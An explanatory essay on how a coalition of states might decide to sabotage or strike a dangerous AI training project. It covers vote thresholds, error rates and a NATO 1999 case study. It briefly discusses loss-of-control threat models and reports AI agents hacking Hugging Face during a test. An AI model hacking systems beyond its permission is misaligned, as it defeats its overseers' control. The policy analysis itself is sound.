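# Consensus rules, vetoes and automatic triggers for coalition action against an AI project

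## What the coalition has to decide, and the terms used

States that want to jointly stop a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) project need a decision rule, which settles whose agreement they must have before they act. Governments have long used such rules in military alliances, the UN Security Council and the European Union. The four main options are unanimity, majority or weighted voting, authority delegated in advance, and triggers that start a response without a new vote.

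Suppose ten states have agreed to act together against AI projects that threaten them. In March, two of their intelligence services report that a rival state outside the group has switched on a data centre with 100,000 AI chips and begun to train a model far larger than any it has built. The rival describes the model as a civilian research assistant. Three of the ten governments want to sabotage the data centre's power supply at once, five want to start with sanctions and a demand for inspection, and two doubt the intelligence. The rival will probably finish training the model in July.

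Such a group is a coalition, whether or not its members are formal allies. Its members may use sanctions, cyber sabotage, seizure or military force as joint coercion.

### Training runs and how to measure them

A training run is the computation that sets an AI model's parameters, from its start to a usable model. The parameters, or weights, are numbers that start out more or less random, and a large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of them. The computer feeds in data, measures how far the model's output is from the right answer, adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The model's behaviour results from these adjustments, so developers don't write it line by line.

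The usual measure of a run's size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. The total is the number of chips times the operations each performs per second in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. If each of the rival's 100,000 chips performs 10^15 operations a second, the data centre performs 10^20 a second and reaches 10^27 FLOP after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

That would be a thousand times the limit in one published draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, with approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter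 than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their limit is strict enough that it would have banned DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

The size of a training run is a useful but imperfect sign of how dangerous the model will be. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the correlation between training computation and scores on standard tests above 95%. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year, so that in three years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 now. They add that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. An intelligence service that can roughly estimate the size of a run from chip deliveries and electricity use may therefore still be unable to tell its government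 how dangerous the model will be.

### Why a training run could look like a security threat

One fear is that developers will lose control of an AI. They can test a finished model, but they cannot reliably read its goals from its weights or set them directly, and a model that can do AI research may help to build a stronger successor. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. They call fully automated AI research an "intelligence recursion" and think that a developer who ran one at full speed would very probably lose control of it. Much smaller failures have already happened. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, mentions AI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test in the summer of 2026.

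The opposite fear is that the rival keeps control and gains a decisive military advantage. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), this would require a sudden leap in military capability, since other states could match a gradual improvement. The new system would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, for instance by locating the missiles that a victim would use to retaliate. A government that expected both might judge a limited attack on data centres or chip factories less risky than waiting. Katzke and Futerman borrow these assumptions from advocates of an AI race, without arguing that they are true, to show that racing would be self-defeating on the advocates' own terms.

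A coalition's members may fear an uncontrolled system or a rival's decisive advantage, and the difference matters when they decide whether to act. An uncontrolled system endangers the rival's friends as well as its enemies, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect even allies of the developing state to be gravely concerned. A decisive advantage threatens the rival's adversaries first, so a member that trades heavily with the rival or trusts its government may see little to fear. Governments could therefore agree on every fact about the training run and still disagree about whether to stop it.

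### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues used the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for a situation in which states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. A government that expects its rivals to wreck a project before completion has less reason to begin it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes relations between the AI superpowers, because large data centres are hard to hide and defend, and hackers or insiders can easily spoil a training run.

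The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but the mechanism differs. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM a state strikes first, to keep the threatening system from coming into existence, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American preemption of Iran's nuclear programme. (Critics dispute whether states could draw red lines clear enough for such deterrence to work.)

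The theory is mostly about states acting alone. In it, a project invites sabotage as soon as any one rival finds the risk unacceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint action only in passing, as "multilateral maiming (joint off-switches)", and leave open how a group of states would decide to use such a switch. The omission hardly matters for two superpowers with their own cyber forces, but it matters a great deal for ten states when some can contribute only intelligence, bases or compliance with an embargo, and all may face the rival's retaliation.

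In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, the United States and China lead a coalition that restrains everyone, including themselves, and are the first two members of its Executive Council. Scher and colleagues prefer to require the consent of only a small number of parties to change the agreement, so that it can adapt quickly.

### What exists in 2026

No coalition of this kind exists. Scher and colleagues conceded that the political will for their agreement was missing. Diplomacy in 2026 has so far produced talks, common standards and promises about supply chains, but no arrangement for joint coercion.

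The closest thing to a trigger is a proposal from 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it, but the United States and China did not. In November, six governments, including France and Canada, joined AI companies in promising a common framework for evaluating advanced models, according to the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026).

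Countries have also begun to form groups. The United States, India and eight other countries signed a declaration on protecting the supply chains behind AI (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). It sets up five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026), though a group that included the main chip suppliers could in principle impose an embargo. Four months before the declaration, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, founded a China-backed World AI Cooperation Organisation (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026).

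The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, expected to meet by November. But when their presidents met in Shenzhen that month, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for human control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A coalition led by both countries looks a long way off. If only one of them led a coalition, the most likely target would be the other, which has nuclear weapons.

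### From evidence to action

A coalition has to get through five steps.

1. Detect: somebody notices the project, through chip purchases, power consumption, satellite images or a whistleblower.
2. Attribute: the members establish who runs the project and which government answers for it. A company may own the chips, and it may have rented them to someone else.
3. Judge the danger: they assess what the run is likely to produce. A data centre that serves an ordinary chatbot to consumers can look much like one that trains a new model.
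4. Decide: they choose whether to act and by what means.
5. Carry out: officials, hackers or armed forces do what the members have chosen.

The decision rule belongs to the fourth step but also affects the others. If members have agreed on a trigger, they have already argued about the danger, and in the crisis they need to establish only that the triggering event occurred. If they have delegated authority, someone else may do both the judging and the deciding. If every target or new measure needs fresh approval, members have to keep repeating the fourth step during the fifth.

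All of this has to fit into the warning time, the interval between the first usable evidence of a project and the point after which stopping it no longer helps. That point may come when training ends, because a finished model can be used at once and its weights copied elsewhere. Scher and colleagues stress that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as any further training, which requires more invasive measures. If attribution and judgement together take 60 days in the March example and preparing the sabotage takes another 20, agencies that spot the run on its first day leave 36 of the 116 days for the decision. If they spot it on the fiftieth day, too little time remains for the other steps, even if the coalition decides immediately.

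### The ladder of measures

The choice in the fourth step is seldom a plain yes or no, because the available measures vary in severity. The draft by Scher and colleagues lists diplomacy, sanctions, visa bans and export controls, followed by more severe but unspecified means of disruption. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the more severe measures in greater detail, starting with espionage and escalating to attacks on data centres and beyond, although they think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary.

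| Measure | Example | Whose participation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic pressure | Members demand a halt and an inspection | As many members as possible |
| Sanctions and export controls | Members stop selling chips to the rival | Every important supplier |
| Covert sabotage | Hackers degrade the training so that the model turns out poor | One capable member |
| Overt cyberattack | Hackers shut down the cooling or the power supply | One capable member |
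| Seizure | Customs officers or a navy take chips in transit | The members that control the route |
| Military strike | Missiles hit the data centre or its power plant | One or a few members, perhaps with bases in others |
| Wider hostilities | Forces attack many data centres or targets unrelated to AI | Potentially the whole coalition |

The facts in the third column limit what any decision rule can achieve. Sanctions fail if one important supplier keeps selling, so a member that voted against them can still defeat them by enforcing them badly. A capable state can carry out sabotage alone even if the coalition votes against it, and the rival may well blame the whole coalition.

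### The four decision rules

Under unanimity, or consensus, a decision passes only if no member objects, so every member has a veto. In the March example, one government that doubts the intelligence could block sanctions that the other nine want.

Under majority voting, no single state has a veto. A qualified majority is a required share of votes above one half. Some institutions weight the votes by population or another measure. With a two-thirds requirement and equal votes, seven of the ten states could impose sanctions over the objections of the other three.

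Members can also delegate authority to an official, a commander, a technical body or a single state. The ten governments might, for example, allow the head of a joint cyber command to interrupt any run above an agreed size. If they grant this power before a crisis, they have pre-delegated it.

A trigger is an observable event that members have agreed will start a stated response without a new vote. For example, members might agree to stop chip exports to a rival on the day it turns inspectors away. A reversed veto is a milder version, in which the response goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. An embargo might begin after ten days unless seven governments vote against it. A coalition can mix these rules, such as by using a trigger for export controls and requiring unanimity for a missile strike.

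### Two errors and two fears

A coalition can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is action against a project that was not dangerous, such as destroying a data centre that was training a weather model. A missed threat is a failure to act in time against a dangerous project, for example because the members are still negotiating over inspections when the rival completes a system that nobody can control. A false alarm can be hard to recognise even afterwards, since a successful attack leaves no finished model to test.

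Members also have reason to fear entrapment and abandonment by one another. Entrapment means that action by a partner or the coalition draws a member into a conflict against its own interest. For example, a state might vote against a strike, lose the vote, and then suffer the rival's retaliation along with everyone else. Abandonment means that a member's partners leave it to face a threat alone. For example, a state next door to the rival might impose sanctions first, and its partners might then drop theirs once the rival cuts off their gas.

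Members can have reason to fear entrapment or abandonment even when the coalition judges the project correctly. A strike on a dangerous training run still entraps a member that would rather live with the danger than fight a nuclear power. A coalition can also abandon the one member that the rival plans to use the model against, even if it is right that the run is harmless to most members.

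## How the number of votes required changes the risk of error

A government that fears entrapment will want a veto over joint coercion, while partners more worried about the AI project will want a rule that gives nobody a veto. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed the general form of this problem in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked which voting rule a rational person would choose for a group before knowing what the group would vote on.

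Any rule exposes that person to two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses he expects from others' decisions against his interest. They are highest if any single member can commit the whole group, fall as the rule requires more agreement, and reach zero under unanimity, since he can block whatever would harm him. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise steeply near unanimity. If a rule requires six votes out of nine, the others can replace a member who asks too much for his vote. If it requires all nine, they need him, so he can gain by holding out. Buchanan and Tullock also count the bargains that never get made as decision costs.

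The best rule minimises the sum of the two costs. Buchanan and Tullock found no reason why this should usually be a simple majority. If a decision could severely harm someone, for example by confiscating his property, he will want a rule close to unanimity and may prefer no collective action to action under a weaker rule. They concluded that a group should use different rules for different matters.

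For a coalition, the external costs are mainly retaliation and lost trade, and the largest decision cost is time. In the March example, the members had at most 36 days to decide. A government that spends three weeks bargaining for compensation before it lifts its veto uses up more than half of that time. The argument supports requiring fewer votes to demand an inspection than to launch missiles.

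Buchanan and Tullock's analysis fits joint coercion imperfectly. A veto protects a member from the coalition's actions but does not protect the other members from the training run. The analysis also assumes that people choosing a rule cannot predict which side of later votes they will be on, but a state that borders the rival can predict this quite well.

### Nine members judge one training run

In Buchanan and Tullock's model, voters disagree because their interests differ. Members of a coalition may also be wrong about the facts, and the number of votes required affects how often their mistakes lead to a wrong decision.

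Suppose a coalition has nine members with one vote each (a real one might weight the votes). Each judges the run independently and votes as it judges. If the run is dangerous, each member says "dangerous" with probability 0.8. If it is harmless, each says so wrongly with probability 0.2. Writing q for whichever of these probabilities applies, the chance that at least k of the nine say "dangerous" is

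P(at least k) = Σ C(9, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(9 − j), summed from j = k to j = 9,

where C(9, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of nine. Under unanimity only one term remains, and for a dangerous run it is 0.8^9, or 13%. With a requirement of six votes, the terms for six, seven, eight and nine votes add up to 0.176 + 0.302 + 0.302 + 0.134, or 91%.

| Votes needed to act | Chance of acting if the run is dangerous | Chance of acting if it is harmless |
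|---|---|---|
| All nine | 13% | Under 0.0001% |
| Eight | 44% | 0.002% |
| Seven | 74% | 0.03% |
| Six | 91% | 0.3% |
| Five | 98% | 2% |
| Any one | Nearly 100% | 87% |

Requiring a unanimous vote almost eliminates false alarms, but the coalition misses 87% of dangerous runs. Lowering the requirement to six votes cuts the share missed to 9%, and the coalition still attacks only about one harmless run in 330. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem: if voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

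### When one member is enough

The group in the last row acts too often, even though each member misjudges a harmless run only a fifth of the time. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why. If each of N agents independently has probability q of wrongly favouring an action, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Here that is 1 − 0.8^9, or 87%. The outcome depends on the most alarmed member, whose estimate of the danger is likely to be too high, just as the winner of an auction has often overestimated the prize's value.

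This can happen even when nobody is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide the risks are too great, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead.

A coalition may face the same problem even if its treaty requires a vote, because one capable member can covertly sabotage a project alone. The N in the formula is then the number of members with that ability. If three of the nine have it and each acts on its own judgement, at least one of them will sabotage a harmless run 49% of the time.

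A veto creates the same problem in reverse, as Bostrom and colleagues point out with the example of the UN Security Council. When action requires unanimity, the least alarmed member decides, so the nine members miss a dangerous run with probability 1 − 0.8^9, or about 87%. This is the same as the rate of false alarms when any one of them can act alone.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. A state could demand stronger evidence before acting alone, because others could have acted and chose not to. Or all the states able to act could vote and follow the majority, so that one extreme estimate doesn't decide the outcome. It's less clear whether a state should get a vote if it intends to go ahead whatever the result.

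Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed it. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues say that people may remember the successes better. Leaks and scientific heresies are also weak evidence about sabotaging a nuclear power's data centre, because the rival might retaliate against coalition members that never agreed to the sabotage.

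### When members rely on the same source

The low false alarm rates in the table depend heavily on the assumption that members judge independently, but allies often share intelligence. If all nine governments rely on the same intercepted message, and the rival planted it, they will all be wrong.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) covers the case where the truth affects votes only through evidence that all the jurors share. A larger jury is less likely to misread that evidence, but it cannot correct evidence that is misleading. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict therefore approaches the chance that the evidence points the right way.

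In the extreme case, nine governments share one source that is right 80% of the time and all read it perfectly, so they always vote the same way. The coalition then acts against 80% of dangerous runs and 20% of harmless ones, whether it requires one vote or nine.

A less extreme case is more worrying because it is harder to notice. Suppose the shared source is right 90% of the time and each government reads it correctly 87.5% of the time. Each government is still right 80% of the time, as in the original example. But by Dietrich and List's formula, the false alarm rate with six votes rises from 0.3% to 10%. Even under unanimity, it rises from less than 0.0001% to 3%.

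The same problem limits how confident a coalition can be after a vote. Suppose one in ten runs of this kind is dangerous. If six of nine independent members say "dangerous", the probability of danger rises from 10% to 88%. If the members all rely on the same source, which is right 90% of the time, even a unanimous vote by a thousand of them cannot raise the probability above 50%. A second, independent source would help such a coalition more than extra votes.

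### When members vote strategically

So far we have assumed that members vote according to their own judgment. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argued that when a verdict must be unanimous, a rational juror may vote against their own judgment, which can lead to more false convictions.

They start from the fact that a vote matters only when it changes the result. Suppose one member's intelligence service thinks the run is harmless. Under unanimity, that member's vote makes a difference only if the other eight have all voted to act. If those eight voted honestly, there are eight reports of danger against one of safety. Starting from even odds, that makes the odds of danger 4^7, or 16,384 to one. The member should therefore ignore its own service and vote to act.

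But the other eight can reason the same way, and if they do, their votes are weaker evidence of what their own services found. In equilibrium, where no member can do better by changing its behaviour alone, a member whose service says "harmless" still votes to act some of the time. If the nine members start from even odds and consider both errors equally bad, it does so 75% of the time.

The coalition then acts against 63% of dangerous runs and 13% of harmless ones. Requiring five votes improves those figures to 98% and 2%, because members then have no reason to vote against their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that when a jury must be unanimous, a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

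People behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, groups of three or six people faced a similar choice under majority or unanimity rules. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence.

The result depends on how much jurors can talk and on what happens when they disagree. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) added communication and mistrials to the model. Under conditions he identified, jurors vote honestly and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. Governments talk for weeks before they use force. After a failed vote, they can gather more intelligence and vote again if the training run hasn't finished.

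Discussion helps only if governments report honestly what they know, and a government that fears war with the rival has a reason to play down alarming intelligence. In an interview in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002), Feddersen said that unanimity seems to promote discussion less well than some people had thought.

The effect is probably weaker among states than among jurors. A government that votes for a strike when its own intelligence points against one risks retaliation and has to defend the decision at home. It might still go along with its allies because it assumes they know something it doesn't, particularly if the measure is secret sabotage. When a missile strike requires unanimity, coalition members seem more likely to veto too often than too rarely.

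### How sure a coalition should be before acting

None of these error rates tells a government which rule to prefer until it decides how bad each error would be. Let p be the probability that the run is dangerous. Let F be the loss from attacking a harmless run instead of leaving it alone, including retaliation and the credibility that repeated false alarms would cost. Let M be the loss from leaving a dangerous run alone instead of stopping it, after subtracting what even a justified attack would cost. Acting has the lower expected loss if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

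p > F / (F + M).

Suppose a government estimates F at $300 billion and M at $1,200 billion. Its threshold is 300/1,500, or 20%. If it thinks the run is 30% likely to be dangerous, it expects to lose $360 billion by doing nothing and $210 billion by acting. It should therefore act, even though the run is probably harmless.

The weak point of this calculation is M, because a government that includes human extinction in it can push the threshold close to zero and justify attacking almost any large data centre. The formula also compares acting now only with never acting. If another week of surveillance would settle the question and still leave time for sabotage, waiting may be better than either.

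The threshold also determines how many votes a coalition should require. If members judge independently and vote honestly, each "dangerous" vote multiplies the odds of danger by four, and each "harmless" vote divides them by four. Suppose again that one in ten such runs is dangerous. Five "dangerous" votes out of nine raise the probability of danger to 31%, six to 88%, and seven to 99%. A government with a threshold of 20% should therefore want a five-vote rule, and one with a threshold of 80% should want a six-vote rule.

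After eight votes, the odds that the project is dangerous are already about 1,820 to one. A government should insist on the ninth vote only if it considers a false alarm more than 1,820 times as bad as a missed threat. Otherwise, unanimity is a poor way to guard against factual mistakes, provided the evidence is independent. A better argument for unanimity is that members have different interests.

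### Members with different stakes

Suppose all nine governments agree that the run is 30% likely to be dangerous. A distant member that requires a 20% likelihood will vote to act. The rival's neighbour, which requires 80% because it expects to bear most of the retaliation, will vote against. The other members learn nothing new about the run from the neighbour's vote, and sharing more intelligence may not change it. The neighbour has the reason for wanting a veto that Buchanan and Tullock described, since the decision could harm it severely.

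A coalition could let members express doubts about the evidence separately from objections based on their interests. In *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018) studied majority rules with veto power, under which a member can vote yes, vote no or cast a veto. A member that merely doubts the intelligence can vote no and accept being outvoted, while the neighbour can still veto a strike it finds unacceptable. Bouton and colleagues showed that such rules leave all members at least as well off as the usual forms of unanimity, and some better off. If nobody uses the veto, nine independent members could be as accurate as under a five-vote rule. This would still depend on members not using the veto to bargain for favours.

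Without a veto, the neighbour might simply refuse to take part. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) models organisations in which nobody can force a sovereign state to obey a vote. In one example, an action would bring each of two members a benefit of 1 but place a burden of 0.5 on one and 1.2 on the other. Together they would gain 0.3, but the second would lose 0.2. The second will take part only if future cooperation is worth more to it than what it saves by refusing. Unanimity avoids this problem because no member has to act against its will. Maggi and Morelli find that organisations may do best with unanimity for high-stakes issues and majority voting for the rest. NATO, which bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 under a consensus rule, fits that pattern.

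Their model assumes that an action works only if every member takes part. This is roughly true of an embargo among the few countries that supply advanced chips, but false for sabotage. Schneider and Slantchev (2013), in *Abiding by the Vote*, drop the assumption and find that unanimity can be far from the best rule for the group as a whole. But in their model states can spend resources against an action as well as for it, so the losers of a vote can do more than stay out. For example, a neighbour that lost a vote on a missile strike could close its airspace to the attackers or warn the rival.

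## Unanimity in practice: NATO target approval over Yugoslavia in 1999

From 24 March to 10 June 1999, NATO bombed the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro) to make President Slobodan Milosevic end the killing and expulsion of ethnic Albanians in the Serbian province of Kosovo. Any of the alliance's then 19 members could have blocked the war, but none did, although several had serious doubts. They argued over the targets instead, and the American general who ran the air campaign later complained that allied vetoes had made it longer.

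### Consensus and silence

According to NATO (2023), member governments make decisions without voting, by consulting until they reach one that all can accept. This rule applies in every committee, including the North Atlantic Council, the top body, where all members sit. The rule is not in the alliance's founding treaty. The Swedish Defence Research Agency's *NATO decision-making* (FOI, 2024) treats it as a custom that has become a core part of how the alliance works.

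NATO often uses a silence procedure. Officials circulate a proposal with a deadline, and it passes if no government objects in time. A government with doubts can let a measure through without voting for it, which *To Protect the Pledge* describes as a way to save face. Every member still keeps its full veto, because a single objection stops the measure.

NATO members can approve an action by staying silent instead of voting yes, and this mattered for Greece, which has religious and historical ties to Serbia. The Congressional Research Service (2003) reports that the Greek government was immensely uncomfortable with going to war but chose not to object because it knew that its allies wanted to act. Its silence did not oblige it to join in. Lambeth (2001), in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, lists 11 allies that flew combat missions alongside the Americans, and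 Greece is not among them.

A doubtful government can give way more easily when it only has to stay silent, which may be one reason unanimity did not paralyse the alliance. Roberts (1999), in *NATO's 'Humanitarian War' Over Kosovo*, argues that members also regretted their failure to act decisively in the Yugoslav wars of 1991–95, and that none wanted to be the first to break with the others. Such pressure does not always prevent objections. In 2003, France, Germany and Belgium broke silence over plans to defend Turkey.

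### From the threat to the first bombs

The Council decided in stages, over more than five months, to use force. On 13 October 1998 it authorised activation orders for air strikes, to support diplomats who were trying to get Yugoslav forces out of Kosovo. Milosevic agreed to comply and NATO called off the strikes, according to NATO's *Kosovo Air Campaign (March-June 1999)* (2024).

With the October orders, the Council approved a three-phase plan in principle. As Lambeth describes it, the first phase would hit air defences and some army installations. The second would extend the bombing to military targets mainly south of the 44th parallel, which runs well south of the capital, Belgrade. The third would add military facilities further north and targets in Belgrade. Each phase was supposed to give Milosevic a reason to yield before the next began.

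The ceasefire broke down over the winter. In mid-January Serbian forces killed at least 40 civilians in the village of Racak, and General Wesley Clark, the American who commanded NATO's forces in Europe, called for air strikes. Other members wanted another round of negotiations. On 30 January the Council compromised by authorizing the Secretary General, Javier Solana, to order air strikes if they proved necessary to make the Serbs negotiate, according to a press account republished by Global Policy Forum.

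Solana could decide when to begin, but his authority covered only the first phase. Talks in France failed in March, and on 20 March Yugoslav forces began a large offensive in Kosovo. On 23 March, 52 days after the Council's decision, Solana told Clark to start, and the bombing began the next evening.

The delegation spared NATO a final debate on whether diplomacy had failed. The alliance had 16 members in January. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland joined less than two weeks before the first strikes, according to *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. By the time they joined, Solana already had the authority to decide when the strikes would start. Hungary was in an especially awkward position because it offered NATO its airspace and airfields but feared that Yugoslavia would retaliate against its ethnic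 Hungarian minority.

The long approach to war also helped Yugoslavia. Lambeth thinks the delay after Racak gave Milosevic time to reinforce his troops, disperse equipment and prepare the expulsions. American officials announced the first attack in advance because they expected a token effort to be enough.

### How the alliance widened its targets

NATO had approved only about 50 targets, mostly air defences, and expected to hit them within two days. Its members were confident because a short bombing campaign had preceded a peace agreement in Bosnia in 1995, and because Milosevic had backed down in October 1998. They also wanted only autonomy for Kosovo, not independence or a change of government in Belgrade. Ivo Daalder and Michael O'Hanlon's *Winning Ugly* (2000) suggests that a long bombing campaign seemed out of proportion to such modest aims and therefore unlikely.

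Milosevic did not yield. His forces sped up the expulsions and, by Lambeth's account, eventually drove most of Kosovo's 1.8 million ethnic Albanians from their homes.

On 27 March the Council approved the second phase of the air campaign after NATO's ambassadors had argued for more than eight hours. The Greek and Italian representatives wanted a pause in the bombing over Easter. Two days later Clark asked to attack the defence and interior ministries in Belgrade, but NATO's political leaders refused, calling it premature.

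The allies changed their minds within days but never formally approved the third phase. Lambeth writes in a note that the Council gave de facto approval on 30 March, but his main text dates the start of the phase to 1 April, the ninth day of the war, when NATO began to hit bridges and other infrastructure in Serbia. On 3 April it destroyed the Yugoslav and Serbian interior ministries in Belgrade. NATO's history of the campaign describes this only as a gradual escalation.

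The Council approved classes of target that belonged to the third phase without endorsing the phase itself. A government could then accept attacks on fuel depots, for example, without a debate at home about bombing a European capital. NATO's leaders resolved at a summit in Washington on 23–25 April that the alliance would not lose, and on 1 May the Council approved a longer list.

NATO's consensus rule proved more flexible in practice than on paper. The flexibility came from ambiguity, and it took a week of failed bombing and televised expulsions to produce it.

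### Who could stop a single target

In 1999 the North Atlantic Council decided by consensus on the use of force, on the second phase of the air campaign and on classes of target. Individual governments separately reviewed individual targets, and no NATO rule required all 19 to do so. Americans who complained about "vetoes" often failed to distinguish between these two processes.

| Who decided | What they decided | How |
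|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic Council | Whether to use force, when to begin the second phase, which classes of target to allow | Consensus |
| Secretary General Solana | When to begin the first phase | Authority delegated by the Council |
| United States, Britain and France | Politically important targets and targets near civilians | Each could object |
| Any member | What its own aircraft would attack and what others could attack from its soil | Each for itself |
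| General Clark and his subordinates | Remaining targets within the Council's limits | Military command |

The sources disagree about the Council's role in reviewing individual targets. GAO lists it among the bodies that often did so. Lambeth maintains that only the United States, Britain and France ever did, and that the other members had a say only on new categories of target. But two episodes he reports fit this poorly. The Dutch government refused to approve an attack on Milosevic's presidential palace because it contained a Rembrandt, and NATO's ambassadors would not approve strikes on occupied barracks for fear of killing too many conscripts.

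It is plausible that three governments regularly took part in reviewing targets, while any other could cause problems if it cared enough. Commanders who wanted to keep the alliance together had good reason to listen to objections even when no procedure required it.

### From the planners to the pilot

In April 1999, American cruise missiles hit the headquarters of Milosevic's Socialist Party, a 23-storey building in Belgrade. Lambeth describes how targets of this kind were usually approved.

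Analysts at a US intelligence centre in England collected satellite and drone images and other intelligence about possible targets. Planners at NATO's military headquarters in Belgium and the US European Command in Germany then assembled a folder on each target, covering its military value and the likely harm to civilians. Lawyers checked each folder against the laws of war. A joint board then reviewed it and passed it to Admiral James Ellis, the American commander in Naples, who sent his recommendations to Clark. Clark checked every target himself against the limits the Council had set.

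Political leaders also had to review the proposed strike on a party headquarters in the middle of the capital. *Bombing by Committee* (Priest, 1999) describes the document that President Bill Clinton, Prime Minister Tony Blair and President Jacques Chirac received. It contained a photograph of the building and an estimate that the attack would kill 50 to 100 government or party employees and as many as 250 civilians in nearby flats.

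Once a target was approved, specialists on Ellis's staff chose the exact points to hit and the weapons to use, with one team working on bombs and another on cruise missiles. For an attack by aircraft, the air operations centre at Vicenza in Italy then added the target to the daily schedule, and a pilot received the mission. Political authorities could still withdraw approval at that point, and some did while the aircraft were on their way. A pilot who couldn't positively identify the target had to bring the bombs home.

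Mobile targets went through a shorter approval process. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wesley Clark's War* (2001), aircraft could attack Yugoslav forces in Kosovo once pilots or intelligence sources had identified them. Finding them was the harder part, because they had scattered and hidden.

### What the review cost

GAO reported in July 2001 that review above the level of the commanding general often added two weeks to target approval. Of 778 fixed targets he had approved, 495 (64%) also needed higher-level approval. More than 150 were still awaiting it when the war ended after 78 days.

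The general was later allowed to approve mobile targets himself, and fixed ones if planners expected fewer than 20 civilian casualties. This left the politically dangerous cases to politicians. NATO adopted the arrangement only "later in the operation", after much of the delay had happened.

Approval also came piecemeal. One official told GAO that planners who wanted to shut down an oil refinery submitted several targets within it but received approval for only some, so the strike left the refinery partly working. Because few new targets were available, aircraft returned to old ones. Lambeth estimates that up to 80% of strikes in the first month hit fixed targets that NATO had already attacked, although he attributes some of this to Yugoslav repairs.

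These figures reflect the American approval process as well as allied vetoes. "Higher approval" included the American president and defence secretary, so some of the 495 targets may never have left the American chain of command. GAO also based its explanations on American military reports and interviews with more than 50 American officers. It asked the officers how the campaign departed from US military doctrine, which favours early and overwhelming force. Italian or French officers might have explained the same two weeks differently.

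Some of the delay began with Clark. During the winter his planners had briefed him on at least 120 targets, but he submitted only 51 for approval, although the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff urged him to send more. This account comes from the magazine's review of Clark's memoirs, which is hostile to him and published by an association that promotes air power, though the review cites Clark's own book for the chairman's urging. On 20 of the first 35 days, bad weather also caused more than half of the planned bombing sorties to fail or not take place.

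### France's objections and General Short's complaint

The sharpest criticism came from Lieutenant General Michael Short, the American who commanded the air campaign. He told a US Senate committee in October 1999 that France had repeatedly vetoed targets and may have prolonged the war, as Tully (1999) reported for Radio Free Europe. Short thought Washington should have put political pressure on Paris. He would have attacked Belgrade at once, and told the senators, "I'd have turned the lights out the first night," according to CBS News. He also wanted to destroy the bridges over the Danube and several military headquarters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* reports that he criticized France for playing "the red card" against whole groups of targets.

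Chirac opposed high-explosive attacks that would put Belgrade's power grid out of action for any length of time. French and American officers looked for an alternative he could accept and settled on bombs that scatter carbon-graphite threads over power lines, short-circuiting them without destroying the equipment. On 3 May American aircraft dropped them on five transformer yards, and 70% of the country lost power.

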